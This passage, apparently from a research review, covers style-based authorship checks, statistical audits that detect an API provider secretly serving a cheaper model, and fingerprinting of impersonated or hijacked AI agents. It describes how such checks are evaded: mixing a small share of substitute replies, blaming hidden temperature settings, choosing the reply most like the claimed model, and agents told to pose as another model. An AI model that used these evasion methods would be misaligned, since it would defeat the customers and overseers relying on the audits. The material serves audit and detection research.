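That conclusion is based on an unusually consistent group of people. Gupta and Ishihara started with 2,144 reviewers and kept the 100 most consistent. Within this group, the average distance between one person's reviews ran from 0.09 to 0.15, well below the 0.20 typical of the whole pool. The experiment therefore compared extremely consistent writers with very consistent ones and included nobody whose tone changes from day to day. The trend might or might not continue among less consistent writers.

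The score also depends on the target's own spread. Suppose it is the average of the distances from an imitation g to the person's n reviews x₁ to xₙ, each scaled to length 1, and let c be the average of those reviews. Then

average distance = ½|g − c|² + ½ × (1/n) × Σ|xᵢ − c|²

The first term measures how far the imitation is from the centre of the person's style. The second term doesn't depend on the imitation, and grows as the person's reviews differ more from each other. With three reviews, it equals a third of the average distance between them, which is about 0.03 for the most consistent person in the group and 0.05 for the least. If imitations of these two people came equally close to the centre of their target's style, the imitation of the more consistent person would therefore score about 0.02 better.

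A genuine new review would show the effect even more clearly. Its distance from the writer's other reviews would be about 0.09 for the most consistent person and 0.15 for the least consistent, so this score rates genuine reviews as worse matches when the writer is less consistent.

When Gupta and Ishihara tested whether imitations did better on familiar topics, they measured topic with separate tools because two measures from the same network could be correlated "partly by construction". But their measure of consistency came from the same network as the score.

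Copying may have strengthened the correlation for Gemini. A review assembled from someone's own sentences resembles that person's other reviews, so its distance from them will depend on how much they vary. But the other models copied little and most still showed a correlation, so copying can't be the whole explanation. Some of the effect may well be real, because three similar reviews give a model a clearer pattern to follow than three dissimilar ones.

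### Learning a style or landing in a wide range

Even if models copy inconsistent writers less closely, those writers are safer only if the check doesn't become more lenient towards them. Gupta and Ishihara used one threshold for everybody. The following invented example uses the same measure of distance:

| | Consistent writer | Variable writer |
|---|---|---|
| Distance of the imitation | 0.22 | 0.32 |
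| Result with a common threshold of 0.26 | Passes | Fails |
| Personal threshold that accepts 95% of the writer's own texts | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| Result with the personal threshold | Fails | Passes |

The model imitates the consistent writer more closely, but personal thresholds reject that imitation and accept the weaker one of the variable writer. A common threshold does the opposite, but it protects the variable writer only by also rejecting many of that writer's genuine texts. Loosening the threshold to accept those texts turns the variable writer from a "goat", whose genuine texts are often rejected, into a "lamb", who is easy to imitate.

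Among the 100 reviewers, any two reviews by the same person were less than 0.2648 apart, so a personal threshold set at the largest distance between that person's own reviews would have been stricter for everyone. Gemini's 32.5% success rate could only have stayed the same or fallen, but the check would have wrongly rejected more genuine reviews. The most consistent reviewers had looked easiest to imitate, and it is unknown whether they still would have under personal thresholds, since theirs would generally have been the strictest.

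Passing a check doesn't prove that a model has learned anything about the target, either. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, tested this with GPT-4o and other models of 2024 and early 2025. They summarised texts by 400 people and had a model rewrite each text from its summary, sometimes with five samples of the person's writing and sometimes with none. A verification system then judged whether the result and the original had the same author. In a separate test, an attribution system named the five most likely authors from everyone in that collection.

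These are the ranges for the four models that the researchers tested both ways:

| Kind of writing | Verified, no samples | Verified, five samples | Among top five authors, no samples | Among top five authors, five samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 93–94% | 95–97% | 84–88% | 87–93% |
| Emails | 85–86% | 96–97% | 27–29% | 56–62% |
| Reddit posts | 49–57% | 56–66% | 19% | 26–36% |
| Blogs | 8–10% | 17–21% | 16–20% | 38–44% |

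Nearly all the news imitations passed, but they passed almost as often when the model was given no samples of the journalist's writing. Most of this success probably came from the summary, because each journalist covers particular subjects and the imitation covered the same events as the original. Only about a fifth of the blog imitations passed, but the writing samples roughly doubled the share that the attribution system linked to the right blogger. The models therefore learned more from the bloggers' samples than from the journalists', even though imitations of journalists passed far more often.

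Wang and colleagues suggest that blogs and forums are harder to imitate because they are informal and varied. This would support the idea that inconsistency protects a writer, but the four collections also differ in topic, length and how lenient the verification system was. The researchers did not compare consistent bloggers with inconsistent ones.

In one of their follow-up tests, the imitations passed less often when all five samples were on the same subject as the text to be written. The rate fell from 95% to 81% for emails and from 68% to 53% for Reddit posts. The researchers think samples from one subject show too little of the person's range. If so, a person whose writing varies is harder to imitate, because a forger needs samples from more than one setting. The result is surprising, though, since samples on the right subject should show the style the person uses for it.

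If a writer is sometimes terse and sometimes formal, a model given samples of both could also blend them into a style in between, which a check based on a mixture model could reject. A forger who knows that the writer is always terse with warehouse staff can avoid this by imitating only the terse style.

The evidence gives some support to the idea that inconsistent writers are harder to copy closely, but it doesn't show that forgers fail more often against them when the check must also accept the writers' own texts. To test this, a researcher could choose writers ranging from very consistent to very inconsistent, set each writer's threshold to reject the same share of genuine texts, and count how many imitations pass.

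### Higher success rates and later models

*Masks and Mimicry* (Alperin, Leekha and colleagues, 2025) reports that attempts to impersonate one of five fan fiction writers fooled a neural verification system 78% of the time. That was the highest rate for any of the writers, and the averages with two of the models were 50% and 55%. The models were openly available and dated from 2023 or earlier, so newer models can't explain why these rates are so much higher than Gupta and Ishihara's. The choice of verification system, the kind of writing and the effort put into the attack probably matter more. The researchers set the system's threshold where the rates of false acceptance and false rejection were equal, and a stricter threshold would have let fewer imitations through. Five writers are too few to show whether the consistency of their writing played a part.

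Zeng and Nini, like Gupta and Ishihara, tested only prompting, in which the forger shows a model some samples and asks for more. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further on an author's work, can change the result. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared the two methods using Pangram, a program that detects AI text. Pangram flagged 97% of the texts from prompted models and 3% of those from fine-tuned models. It doesn't test whether a text passes as a particular author's. But Zeng and Nini suspect that the neural verification systems reject prompted imitations partly because the imitations look machine-made. If so, those systems could find fine-tuned imitations harder to reject.

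Detectors have improved since then. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports that the latest version of Pangram and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of texts written entirely by AI, with almost no false alarms on human writing in English. A forger's message may be harder to catch, because a person usually decides what it should say and the model supplies the wording. On a smaller set of texts with human ideas and AI prose, the best model recognised the prose as AI-written 81% of the time. That set includes human drafts that AI had only lightly edited, so a message that AI worded from scratch might be easier to recognise. Detection also does little to expose a forger if the genuine writer has AI polish every message.

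Desai and colleagues also tested impersonation with Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026. They gave it only a Reddit account's name and the community it posted in, and asked for two comments in that user's style. They then showed each comment to the same model and asked who had written it, without giving it a list of candidates.

The model attributed at least one of its own imitations to the user it was imitating for 74 (45%) of the 166 accounts that it both said it knew and could recognise from a real comment. It never did so for the 149 accounts that it neither knew nor recognised. Naming one user out of everyone on Reddit is much harder than answering yes or no about a single user, so 45% is a high rate. But the same model wrote and judged the imitations, so the same errors about how the user writes may have affected both steps. A separate verification system or a friend of the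 user might not have been fooled.

In this test, the forger did not have to supply writing samples, because the model had apparently learned the users' styles from their public posts. Obscure users were protected because the model could not imitate users whose writing it had not learned, though a forger might get around that by supplying samples. Desai and colleagues did not compare consistent users with inconsistent ones, so the effect of an unpredictable style is still untested for the newest models.

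## Checking which model produced a text

The genuine source can also be a language model. Customers usually reach a model through an API, which lets their software send requests to a provider's computers and receive text back. They choose a model by name and pay its price, but the provider can save money by using a cheaper model for some requests. If the API returns only text, the customer has to judge from the text which model wrote it.

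Researchers can test this kind of style check unusually well. When a model's weights (the numbers that training produced) are public, an auditor can run a genuine copy, generate as many known samples as necessary, and mix in a known share of replies from a substitute.

Some customers are probably getting the wrong model. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 unofficial resellers of well-known models in use across 187 research papers. They tested 24 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's service for one model) from three resellers, and 11 failed a test that identifies a model from its answers. One Google model answered 84% of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own API, but only about 37% through the resellers. An unstable service could also cause a low score, so Zhang and colleagues don't treat one as evidence of substitution by itself.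 They require the answers to match those of another specific model, and even then they call the evidence supportive, not conclusive.

### Why an honest model's answers vary

A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, and the software turns these scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. The temperature T controls how random the draw is:

probability of token i = exp(scoreᵢ/T) ÷ Σ exp(scoreⱼ/T), summed over all tokens j

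If one token's score is 1 higher than another's, the first token is 2.7 times as likely as the second at a temperature of 1, and 7.4 times as likely at 0.5. At zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score.

Providers adjust other settings too, often without documenting them. Some providers exclude unlikely tokens from sampling. Presence and repetition penalties lower the scores of tokens that have already appeared. A provider may also put a hidden system prompt (standing instructions to the model) before each request, or quantize the weights (store them at lower precision to save memory). An honest provider can make any of these changes and still serve the model it advertises, although customers may disagree about which changes are acceptable.

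The same request can produce different answers even at temperature zero, as Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out. One reason is that rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. In a 16-bit format that many models use, adding 0.0016 to 0.0027 and then adding 1 gives about 1.008, but adding the two small numbers to 1 one at a time gives exactly 1. The order can depend on the type and number of graphics processors and on how many requests they handle together. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where this changed the model's next word. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, so the model wrote "have" instead, and everything after it could then differ too.

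Yuan and colleagues ran the same models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. For one model that reasons at length before answering, accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. Using 32-bit arithmetic removed nearly all the variation.

The software that runs a model also affects its output. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, compared five popular programs with a reference program, keeping the weights, hardware and temperature the same. One model's score on school mathematics problems ranged from 62% to 78%. The paper attributes such differences partly to rounding and partly to the programs' different default settings. A customer who saw only the 62% score might reasonably suspect they had been given a cheaper model.

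### Comparing two batches of text

Gao and colleagues' Model Equality Testing compares a batch of replies from the API with a batch from a genuine copy of the model.

1. The auditor chooses a set of prompts, such as 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles to continue, and collects about ten replies to each from both sources.
2. For any two replies to the same prompt, the auditor counts the positions at which they have the same token. If the API's tokens aren't visible, the auditor compares characters instead.
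3. The auditor averages these counts over pairs of genuine replies, pairs of API replies, and mixed pairs with one of each, then calculates a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy:

   distance = genuine average + API average − 2 × mixed average

4. The auditor shuffles the replies between the two batches many times and recalculates the distance each time. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the test flags the API, with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

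Suppose two genuine replies match at 12 positions on average, two API replies also match at 12, and a genuine reply and an API reply match at only 10. The distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 10 = 4. If both batches came from the same model, the three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero.

The test can also detect an API whose replies vary too little. If API replies match each other at 20 positions while mixed pairs match at 12, the distance is 12 + 20 − 24 = 8. Gao and colleagues saw something like this at the search company Perplexity. Asked to continue a passage about a book of interviews, the genuine model named various publishers and dates. All three Perplexity replies they print name St. Martin's Press and 1988. A lower temperature than requested could produce that pattern without a change of model.

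In simulations, the method's median power was 77% against versions of a model that had lower precision or a hidden watermark. Replacing the whole model was easier to detect. Even when comparing characters, the test detected every swap between different models except some within the Llama family, where power was about 75%.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models and flagged 11. They accepted two versions of each model as genuine, one at full precision and one at 16 bits, and flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both. This rule protects honest providers but makes the test somewhat less powerful. It doesn't allow for different temperatures, penalties or system prompts, so a flag shows that the text is different but not why. Perplexity's version of one Llama model was about as far from the genuine model as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, but this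 doesn't show that Perplexity had replaced the model.

### Ranking one reply among a hundred

Model Equality Testing repeats each prompt several times, and a dishonest provider might notice the repetition and send those requests to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends each prompt to the API only once.

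1. The auditor sends 100 ordinary prompts to the API, then has a genuine copy of the model answer each prompt 100 times.
2. The auditor scores every reply with the genuine model. For each token, the auditor looks up its place in the model's ordering of possible next tokens, where the favourite is first. The score is the average logarithm of these places, so it is low for predictable text.
3. For each prompt, the auditor calculates r, the share of the 100 genuine replies that score below the API's reply, breaking ties at random.
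4. If the API serves the genuine model, its reply is equally likely to fall anywhere among the others, so the 100 values of r should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The auditor sorts them from smallest to largest and measures the departure from an even spread with the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

   ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)²

Here n is the number of prompts and r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest value. The values shift towards 1 if a substitute's word choices are improbable under the genuine model, and towards 0 if the substitute writes more predictably. The test can detect either shift.

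Zhu and colleagues ran three small models on a second type of graphics processor, and the test flagged them 6% to 9% of the time, not much more than the intended 5%. This is consistent with the rounding problem, which can change an individual answer without much changing how likely different answers are. An auditor therefore can't count on exact matches but can still compare many short replies statistically.

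The rank-based test also tolerates trivial differences in format. One provider's copy of the Mistral model left out the space at the start of each reply, which shifted every character by one position. Model Equality Testing flagged this copy every time, while the rank-based test flagged it 19% of the time. Restoring the space lowered Model Equality Testing's rate to 21%.

Small changes to the weights were much harder to detect. The researchers averaged the power over all possible shares of substituted replies, from none to all. The average was between 39% and 64% against 4-bit versions of the three models, but only 5% to 13% against 8-bit versions. Flagging 5% of APIs at random would match the lowest of these results.

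The rank-based test also flags a changed temperature. Zhu and colleagues see this as useful, since a customer who pays to control the temperature should get the one they asked for. But if a provider chooses its own settings and doesn't publish them, the same sensitivity produces false alarms.

### The 2025 audit

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested several ways of catching a provider that uses a cheaper model. One of them, Model Equality Testing, often failed to detect 8-bit versions. For a smaller Llama model, its power stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, even when the 8-bit version wrote every reply. It could detect a complete replacement of a larger model, but its power fell to about 5% when only a fifth of the replies came from the 8-bit version.

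The 77% that Gao and colleagues report is a median over several kinds of change, including watermarks and 4-bit versions, which probably explains part of the gap. The rest of the provider's advantage comes from mixing the substitute's replies with the original model's. If the substitute writes a fifth of the replies, the average features of the text shift only a fifth as far as they would if it wrote them all. Model Equality Testing measures distance as a squared difference between such averages, so the distance shrinks to a twenty-fifth.

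Neural networks trained to tell original models from their 8-bit versions were right about half the time, no better than guessing. In earlier work, a similar setup told different models apart with about 98% accuracy. So a substitute with its own recognisable style is much easier to detect than a slightly degraded copy.

Cai and colleagues also found that honest hosts of the same model can look different. They sent 100 requests at temperature zero to various API services, and none of the replies exactly matched those from their own copy. They cite the distances that Gao and colleagues measured for Together.ai, a reputable host, as evidence that different software can make the test give false results. However, Together.ai passed all of Gao and colleagues' tests, which weakens this example. Pape and colleagues provide better evidence for the same concern, because they found large score differences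 with identical weights.

If a model scores below its published results, a dishonest provider can blame the temperature, and the customer can't disprove this without knowing the setting.

### One temperature for the whole batch

An auditor can accept a wider range of settings as honest, but this makes the null hypothesis composite, which can remove most of the test's power. *API-TAIL*, from October 2026, tries to estimate and remove the effect of the provider's settings before testing whether the provider has substituted another model.

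The method starts by measuring how surprising each reply is to the claimed model. The surprise of a token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. At each position t, the auditor runs the genuine model on the prompt and the text so far, and calculates three numbers at a chosen temperature T:

- sₜ, the surprise of the token that the API returned
- Hₜ, the average surprise of a token drawn from the model at that position (the entropy)
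- σₜ², the variance of that surprise

The score for the whole reply is

z(T) = Σ (sₜ − Hₜ) ÷ √(Σ σₜ²), summed over its tokens

Suppose the expected total surprise for a reply under the model is 40, with an SD of 5, and the actual total is 58. Then z is (58 − 40)/5 = 3.6. We subtract the expected total because some positions have many reasonable next words. A token with a probability of 2% is unremarkable where fifty tokens were equally likely, but much more surprising than expected where another token was almost certain.

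If the API really sampled from the model at temperature T, the scores would be centred on zero with an SD of about 1. But if the provider used a higher temperature than the auditor assumes, nearly every reply would look too surprising. The method therefore tries temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and chooses the one that brings the sum of all the scores closest to zero:

T̂ = the value of T that makes |Σ z(T)| smallest, summed over all replies

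The auditor fits one temperature to the entire batch, which can remove much of the effect of a hidden setting because that setting affects every reply. If a substitute answers one request in ten, its replies can remain surprising after the adjustment. Fitting a separate temperature to each reply would make many of the substitute's replies look normal.

Next, the auditor counts the replies with a score above 3. If the scores followed a normal distribution exactly, about one genuine reply in 740 would exceed 3, so a batch of 200 would usually contain none. In practice, some settings push more genuine replies above 3, because a word penalty or a system prompt changes the text in ways that no single temperature can reproduce.

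To allow for this, the auditor runs the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, depending on the model and the type of request. These include different temperatures and limits on unlikely tokens, presence and repetition penalties, a default system prompt, and lower precision. For each configuration, the auditor simulates 2,000 honest audits and finds the count that at most 5% of them exceed. The auditor uses the highest of these counts as the threshold. In the published tests, the thresholds for 200 replies were between five and eight.

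### What the adjustment gained

The researchers tested the method on Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, two models with public weights, through 26 endpoints that appeared to serve them as advertised. They selected each endpoint by its documentation and by whether it applied requested temperature changes, but nobody independently confirmed which model it was running. One protocol used fixed settings and replies of at most 30 tokens, and the other used each provider's default settings and replies of up to 400 tokens. No endpoint had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%.

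The power measurements used batches of replies from the genuine model with real replies from cheaper models mixed in. The table shows the results for the main substitute in each test, with 200 requests and a 10% chance that the substitute answered each request.

| Claimed model | Main substitute | Length of replies | Audits that caught the substitute | Highest false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
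| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B | Short | 33% | 3.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B | Long | 69% | 0.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Short | 89% | 0.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Long | 100% | 6.9% |

Model Equality Testing and the rank-based test caught none of these substitutions when the researchers calibrated them over the same list of configurations. This comparison covered only the short replies.

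TokenRhythm Technologies, which made the new method, ran the comparison and had to adapt both older tests. For example, it gave Model Equality Testing two replies per prompt instead of the usual ten or so. The smaller number doesn't explain the failure, because the test also had zero power in a separate check on Qwen with ten replies per prompt, even when a quarter of the replies came from the substitute. But neither test originally had to allow for such a wide range of settings, and the company didn't give either one a way to estimate the temperature first.

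Modelling the temperature seems to account for most of the difference. The company's own method also caught nothing in three of the four tests when its threshold had to cover every temperature, and modelling the temperature recovered much of the lost power. In the fourth test, which used short replies from Gemma, this step made little difference. The older tests might gain from a similar adjustment.

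The method of fitting the temperature also mattered. Maximum likelihood, the usual method, gives more weight to replies whose surprise is more variable. For long replies from Qwen, it gave almost the same temperature as the researchers' method but left more high scores under some of the honest penalties, so the threshold had to rise from five to ten. A substitute that answers a tenth of 200 requests writes only about 20 replies, and the power to detect it dropped from 69% to 6%.

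The list of legitimate configurations also has to be realistic. The researchers knew from earlier work that Qwen's developer applies a presence penalty on its own service. When they removed penalties from the list, their method flagged that service in 27% of audits with short replies. With penalties included, the rate was at most 3.5%. Another provider openly adds its own system prompt, and the method flagged it in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones. The list included a default system prompt, but it evidently didn't have the same effect as the provider's. These flags are false alarms only if the customer accepts the added prompt as part of the service.

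### The substitute it missed

The method caught 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of the 16 tests across all substitutes. The other three all involved Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the claimed model and the substitute closest to it.

In one of them, the method failed almost completely. The replies came from the developer's own platform, with its default settings and a limit of 400 tokens. When the substitute wrote 10% of the replies, the method never detected it, with either 200 or 400 requests. When the substitute wrote a quarter of the replies, the method detected it only 7% of the time. But the method detected the same substitute 69% of the time in long replies from another provider, and 42% of the time in short replies from the developer's platform.

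The difference must therefore come partly from how the platform served the model. *API-TAIL* doesn't identify the cause, but the platform's default settings may have produced text with few unlikely words. The method counts only replies that are too surprising, so it would pass a substitute whose replies are ordinary or unusually predictable. Sending more requests can't expose a substitute that produces outliers no more often than some of the honest configurations do, because the threshold rises along with the count.

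The measured power also applies only to a provider that runs the claimed model with default settings and substitutes up to a quarter of the replies. A provider that replaced every reply might be easier to catch because it would produce more outliers, but the temperature adjustment could also compensate for more of the difference.

### Long conversations

The methods so far compare replies to separate prompts. In a conversation, replies also vary with the earlier messages. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) studies a provider that uses the genuine model for the first four turns of an eight-turn conversation and a cheaper one for the rest. Because the customer's software resends the whole conversation with every request, the last four turns account for 79% of the input tokens, and the switch can save more than half the cost.

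When a cheaper model takes over partway through a conversation, it partly copies the style of the earlier replies. A neural network trained to recognise models detected Claude Haiku substituting for Claude Sonnet 87% of the time when Haiku had written all the replies, but 54% of the time when it took over from Sonnet.

Conversation history also changes a genuine model's output. When Tian asked for a random digit in a new conversation, one Gemma model answered 3 in 94% of cases, but in long conversations it answered 7 in 77%. With genuine samples from new conversations as its reference, Model Equality Testing wrongly flagged all nine models Tian tested, each in at least 55% of trials.

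In Tian's method, the auditor sends the same conversation to the official model and collects four replies for comparison. A neural network scores how much the reply being checked and the four comparison replies resemble the claimed model's writing, and the auditor ranks all five. A reply that did come from the claimed model is equally likely to take any place, so it comes last a fifth of the time. To keep false alarms at 5%, the auditor can flag only a quarter of last-place replies, chosen at random. This limits the chance of detecting a substitute model to 25% on one turn, even if its reply always comes last. Combining four turns raised the detection rate to 81%, with a false-alarm rate of 5.6%. The method doesn't need the model's weights, and 16 comparison replies cost about 45 cents for Sonnet.

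Here too, using the right genuine samples mattered more than the choice of test. With genuine samples from the same conversations, a version of the two-batch comparison caught every substitute when it used a neural network to compare the replies, but only 58% when it compared characters. The samples also have to be collected close to the time of the conversation. In a smaller trial with comparison replies collected two to four days later, Tian's ranking method wrongly flagged three of 24 honest conversations.

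The ranking method detects fewer substitutions if the provider knows how the auditor scores replies. In tests on models with public weights, the provider generated eight replies to each prompt with the cheaper model and returned the one most like the claimed model's output. The detection rate fell from 90% to 78%, but the provider had to pay for all eight replies.

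## Impersonated and hijacked agents

A checker testing which model is behind an API usually has only text to compare. An agent also leaves a record of its actions, such as the tools it called, the pages it opened and how long it paused between clicks, which gives the checker more features to compare. But these features depend on the agent's instructions and its harness (the software around the model) as well as the model, and they change between runs.

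### The same task ten times

In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) gave four models 200 questions that each required facts from more than one article. At each step, the agent could search for articles, open one, or give its final answer. Mehta ran every model ten times on every question, for a total of 8,000 runs, and counted the different sequences of actions in each set of ten.

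| Model | Different sequences in ten runs | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.3 | 81.5% |
| GPT-5 | 2.4 | 79.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.2 | 72.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.2 | 73.7% |

Models also varied more on some questions than on others. When a model used at most two sequences for a question, it answered correctly 82% to 87% of the time, compared with 41% to 65% when it used four or more. Difficult questions probably cause much of the variation and the errors. A profile built from easy tasks would therefore make an agent look steadier than it is, so a check based on that profile would raise false alarms on harder tasks.

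Counting sequences doesn't show how different they are. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, measured this for six models that could use ten simulated tools, including a calendar, a contact list and email. Each model did 19 office tasks ten times. For two runs of the same task, the similarity in the order of tools is

1 − (insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other) ÷ (length of the longer sequence)

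If one run searches the email, looks up a contact and creates a meeting, and another skips the contact lookup, the similarity is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. The average over all tasks and models was 0.87. The arguments, which are the details an agent fills in when it calls a tool, varied more. If two runs create a meeting with the same date and time but different titles, they share two of four distinct details and score 0.5. Arguments averaged 0.69 overall and 0.52 on tasks with deliberately vague instructions. The final messages to the user were identical less than 5% of the time.

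The order of tools was the most consistent of these features, but it may be a poor way to recognise an agent. Anyone who has to find an email, look up its sender and schedule a meeting will probably do so in that order, including an impostor. Yagubyan did not compare one model's sequences with another's, so the 0.87 measures consistency, not distinctiveness.

The task also has a large effect on what an agent does. In *AgentSpy*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) recorded the commands, files and internet hosts a coding agent used, and compared the proportions in which it used them. Three runs of the same task had an average similarity of 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1. When one or two of the three runs came from a very different task, the average fell to 0.30. One of the three pairs in such a set still comes from the same task, so the other two must have averaged only about 0.15. A profile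 that covers all of an agent's work will therefore be very loose, and a checker who knows the task can use a much narrower one.

### Habits that last from run to run

Despite this variation, researchers can tell agents apart very accurately. For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a website that recorded visitors' typing, scrolling and mouse movements. Seven browsing agents, with 1,000 trials each, and 56 students used it to book flights, shop and post in a forum. The researchers trained a classifier on 80% of the sessions and tested it on the rest. Its F1 score was above 0.99, where 1 is perfect. A classifier that used only technical details of the browser, such as screen size and fonts, scored about 0.8, because some of the agents ran in identical browsers.

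Many of the habits were easy to see. Manus, an agent from Meta, held each key down for 53 milliseconds on average, while the open-source agent Browser Use held it for 10. ChatGPT Agent pasted its text with the Windows keyboard shortcut even when its browser reported running on a Mac. Another open-source agent, Skyvern, inserted most of a long text at once and typed only the last 20 characters. Its published code contains that rule and sets a pause of 10 milliseconds between keys, close to the average of 9.5 that Wang and colleagues measured.

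These results don't conflict with the variation that Mehta and Yagubyan measured. Skyvern's model may write something different every time, but the program types it in the same way, like the colleague whose greetings vary but whose punctuation doesn't. A checker therefore sees a wide range in the wording, but the typing stays within a narrow range that few other agents share.

Final messages in Yagubyan's study almost never matched word for word. But in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) used a few turns of conversation to identify which of six models was speaking, with 98% accuracy. Their classifier used word and character frequencies, punctuation and reply length, which can stay much the same when the sentences change.

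Since Skyvern's typing comes from its code, a fingerprint based on such habits may identify the harness rather than the model. *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro et al., 2026) controlled for this by running 14 models in the same harness. The models answered questions using Wikipedia and shopped on Amazon while a script on each page recorded their clicks, scrolls and keystrokes. A classifier that used these recordings to identify the model had an average F1 across models of 0.73 to 0.79, depending on the set of tasks, compared with about 0.07 for guessing. The most useful features measured timing, such as how long a model paused before its first action and how much its pauses varied.

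The classifier needed a fairly long record. Its average F1 was 0.27 after ten events, 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100, close to the 0.75 it reached with complete sessions. An agent that opens one page and submits one form may therefore finish before a checker can recognise its model.

### How harnesses and instructions change a fingerprint

Lugoloobi and colleagues also ran six of the models in a second harness. Training and testing on sessions from the same harness gave an F1 of about 0.80 to 0.83. Training on one harness and testing on the other gave only 0.10 to 0.21, about what guessing would give. Training on sessions from both harnesses raised F1 back to between 0.74 and 0.81. So the models differed from each other in both harnesses, but in different ways in each.

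Changing the instructions had a similar effect. In a test with four models, F1 fell from 0.917 to 0.443 when the instructions for a shopping task prescribed a particular way of browsing. A new classifier trained on sessions with those instructions reached 0.955. A classifier trained on one website scored only 0.26 to 0.30 on the other.

For operators, the main problem is false alarms. If a company moves its agent to a new harness or rewrites its instructions, a check based on old samples may reject the genuine agent. An operator who knows about the change can collect new samples, but the people who run a website the agent visits usually don't know about it.

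The harness can also make agents with the same model easy to tell apart. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared six web agents, three of which ran on GPT-5.4-mini. A classifier using request timing, network connection details and behaviour on the page identified all six without error. The connection details partly reveal which software sent the request, like the application names in COMPA, so this test used more than behaviour.

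Instructions may change an agent's writing more easily than some of its other habits. In *AgentTrace*, Zhao, Wu and Zhang (2026) told five open models to claim to be GPT-4o, then tried to identify them and the real GPT-4o. A classifier based on writing style was right only 30% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. It recognised the real GPT-4o in 94% of trials, but its published scores imply that it also mistook the other models for GPT-4o in about 40% of their trials.

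The researchers then tested how each model corrects its mistakes, which the instructions didn't mention. They asked the agent to copy an awkward string of characters exactly into a tool's input. Models divide text into tokens differently, so some made errors that the tool rejected, and the agent tried to repair the input. The sequence of repairs identified the model 96% of the time after 50 strings and 65% after one. Two sizes of Llama model use the same tokens and tended to fail in the same way at first, so the first result alone could not tell them apart. Adding the repairs raised accuracy for that pair to 93%. Zhao and colleagues kept the tools and retry rules the same throughout, so it is unknown whether these habits would persist through a change of harness any better than browsing habits do.

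### Impostors with a different model

In the earlier example, a thief places orders in the name of a company's purchasing agent. If the thief's program runs on a different model, these experiments suggest that the company has a good chance of noticing, as long as it has recent samples from its own agent in the same harness and on similar tasks.

That chance is probably lower than the accuracy figures suggest, because most of those figures come from attribution, and a thief may use a model that isn't on the classifier's list. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested this by leaving each model out of the training data in turn and measuring how well the classifier separated the omitted model's sessions from those of familiar models. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, GPT-5.4 scored 0.84 on one set of tasks. Most models scored above 0.6.

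The exception was Seed-2.0-Lite, which was the easiest model to identify when the classifier had seen it before, with an F1 of 96% on one set of tasks. As an unknown model, it scored below 0.5 on three of the four sets, including 0.38 on one. The classifier apparently treated its sessions as typical of some other model. A purchasing agent that ran on that other model would be at particular risk from an impostor using Seed.

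### Impostors with the same model

A thief can also use the same model as the company, since many agents run on a few popular ones. The two agents may then differ only in their system prompts. White and colleagues tested how well a neural network could tell whether two conversations came from the same agent when all the agents used the same model and only their system prompts could differ. The test used prompts that were new to the network. The network scored a pair from the same agent higher than a pair from different agents 77% of the time, or 94% with 50 conversations per agent.

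These prompts gave the agents different roles and manners. Similar prompts were harder to tell apart, even with a classifier trained on labelled conversations with both versions. The classifier could distinguish a prompt from a short summary of it almost 99% of the time, but from a paraphrase less than 80% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A company would usually have no labelled conversations from the impostor, so it could not train such a classifier in advance.

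If a thief copies a whole agent, including its model, instructions, memory and harness, and gives it the same sort of work, the copy will behave exactly like the original and no style check can detect it. Telling them apart would require evidence other than behaviour, such as a credential or a record of which computer sent an order.

### The likelihood ratio for a hijacked agent

A hijacked agent poses the same difficulty without any copying, because the company's own agent still produces the output. The likelihood ratios in this table show the difficulty. Each ratio is the first probability divided by the second, and the first three rows use the results from White and colleagues.

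| What has happened | Suspicious result | Probability if this has happened | Probability if nothing is wrong | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impostor uses another model | Classifier names another model | 99.6% | 2% | About 50 |
| Impostor uses the same model with other instructions | One pair of conversations doesn't match | 90.5% | 63.3% | 1.4 |
| Same impostor, 50 conversations per agent | Conversations don't match | 92.7% | 23.9% | 3.9 |
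| Agent is hijacked but its style is unchanged | Any of these | p | p | 1 |

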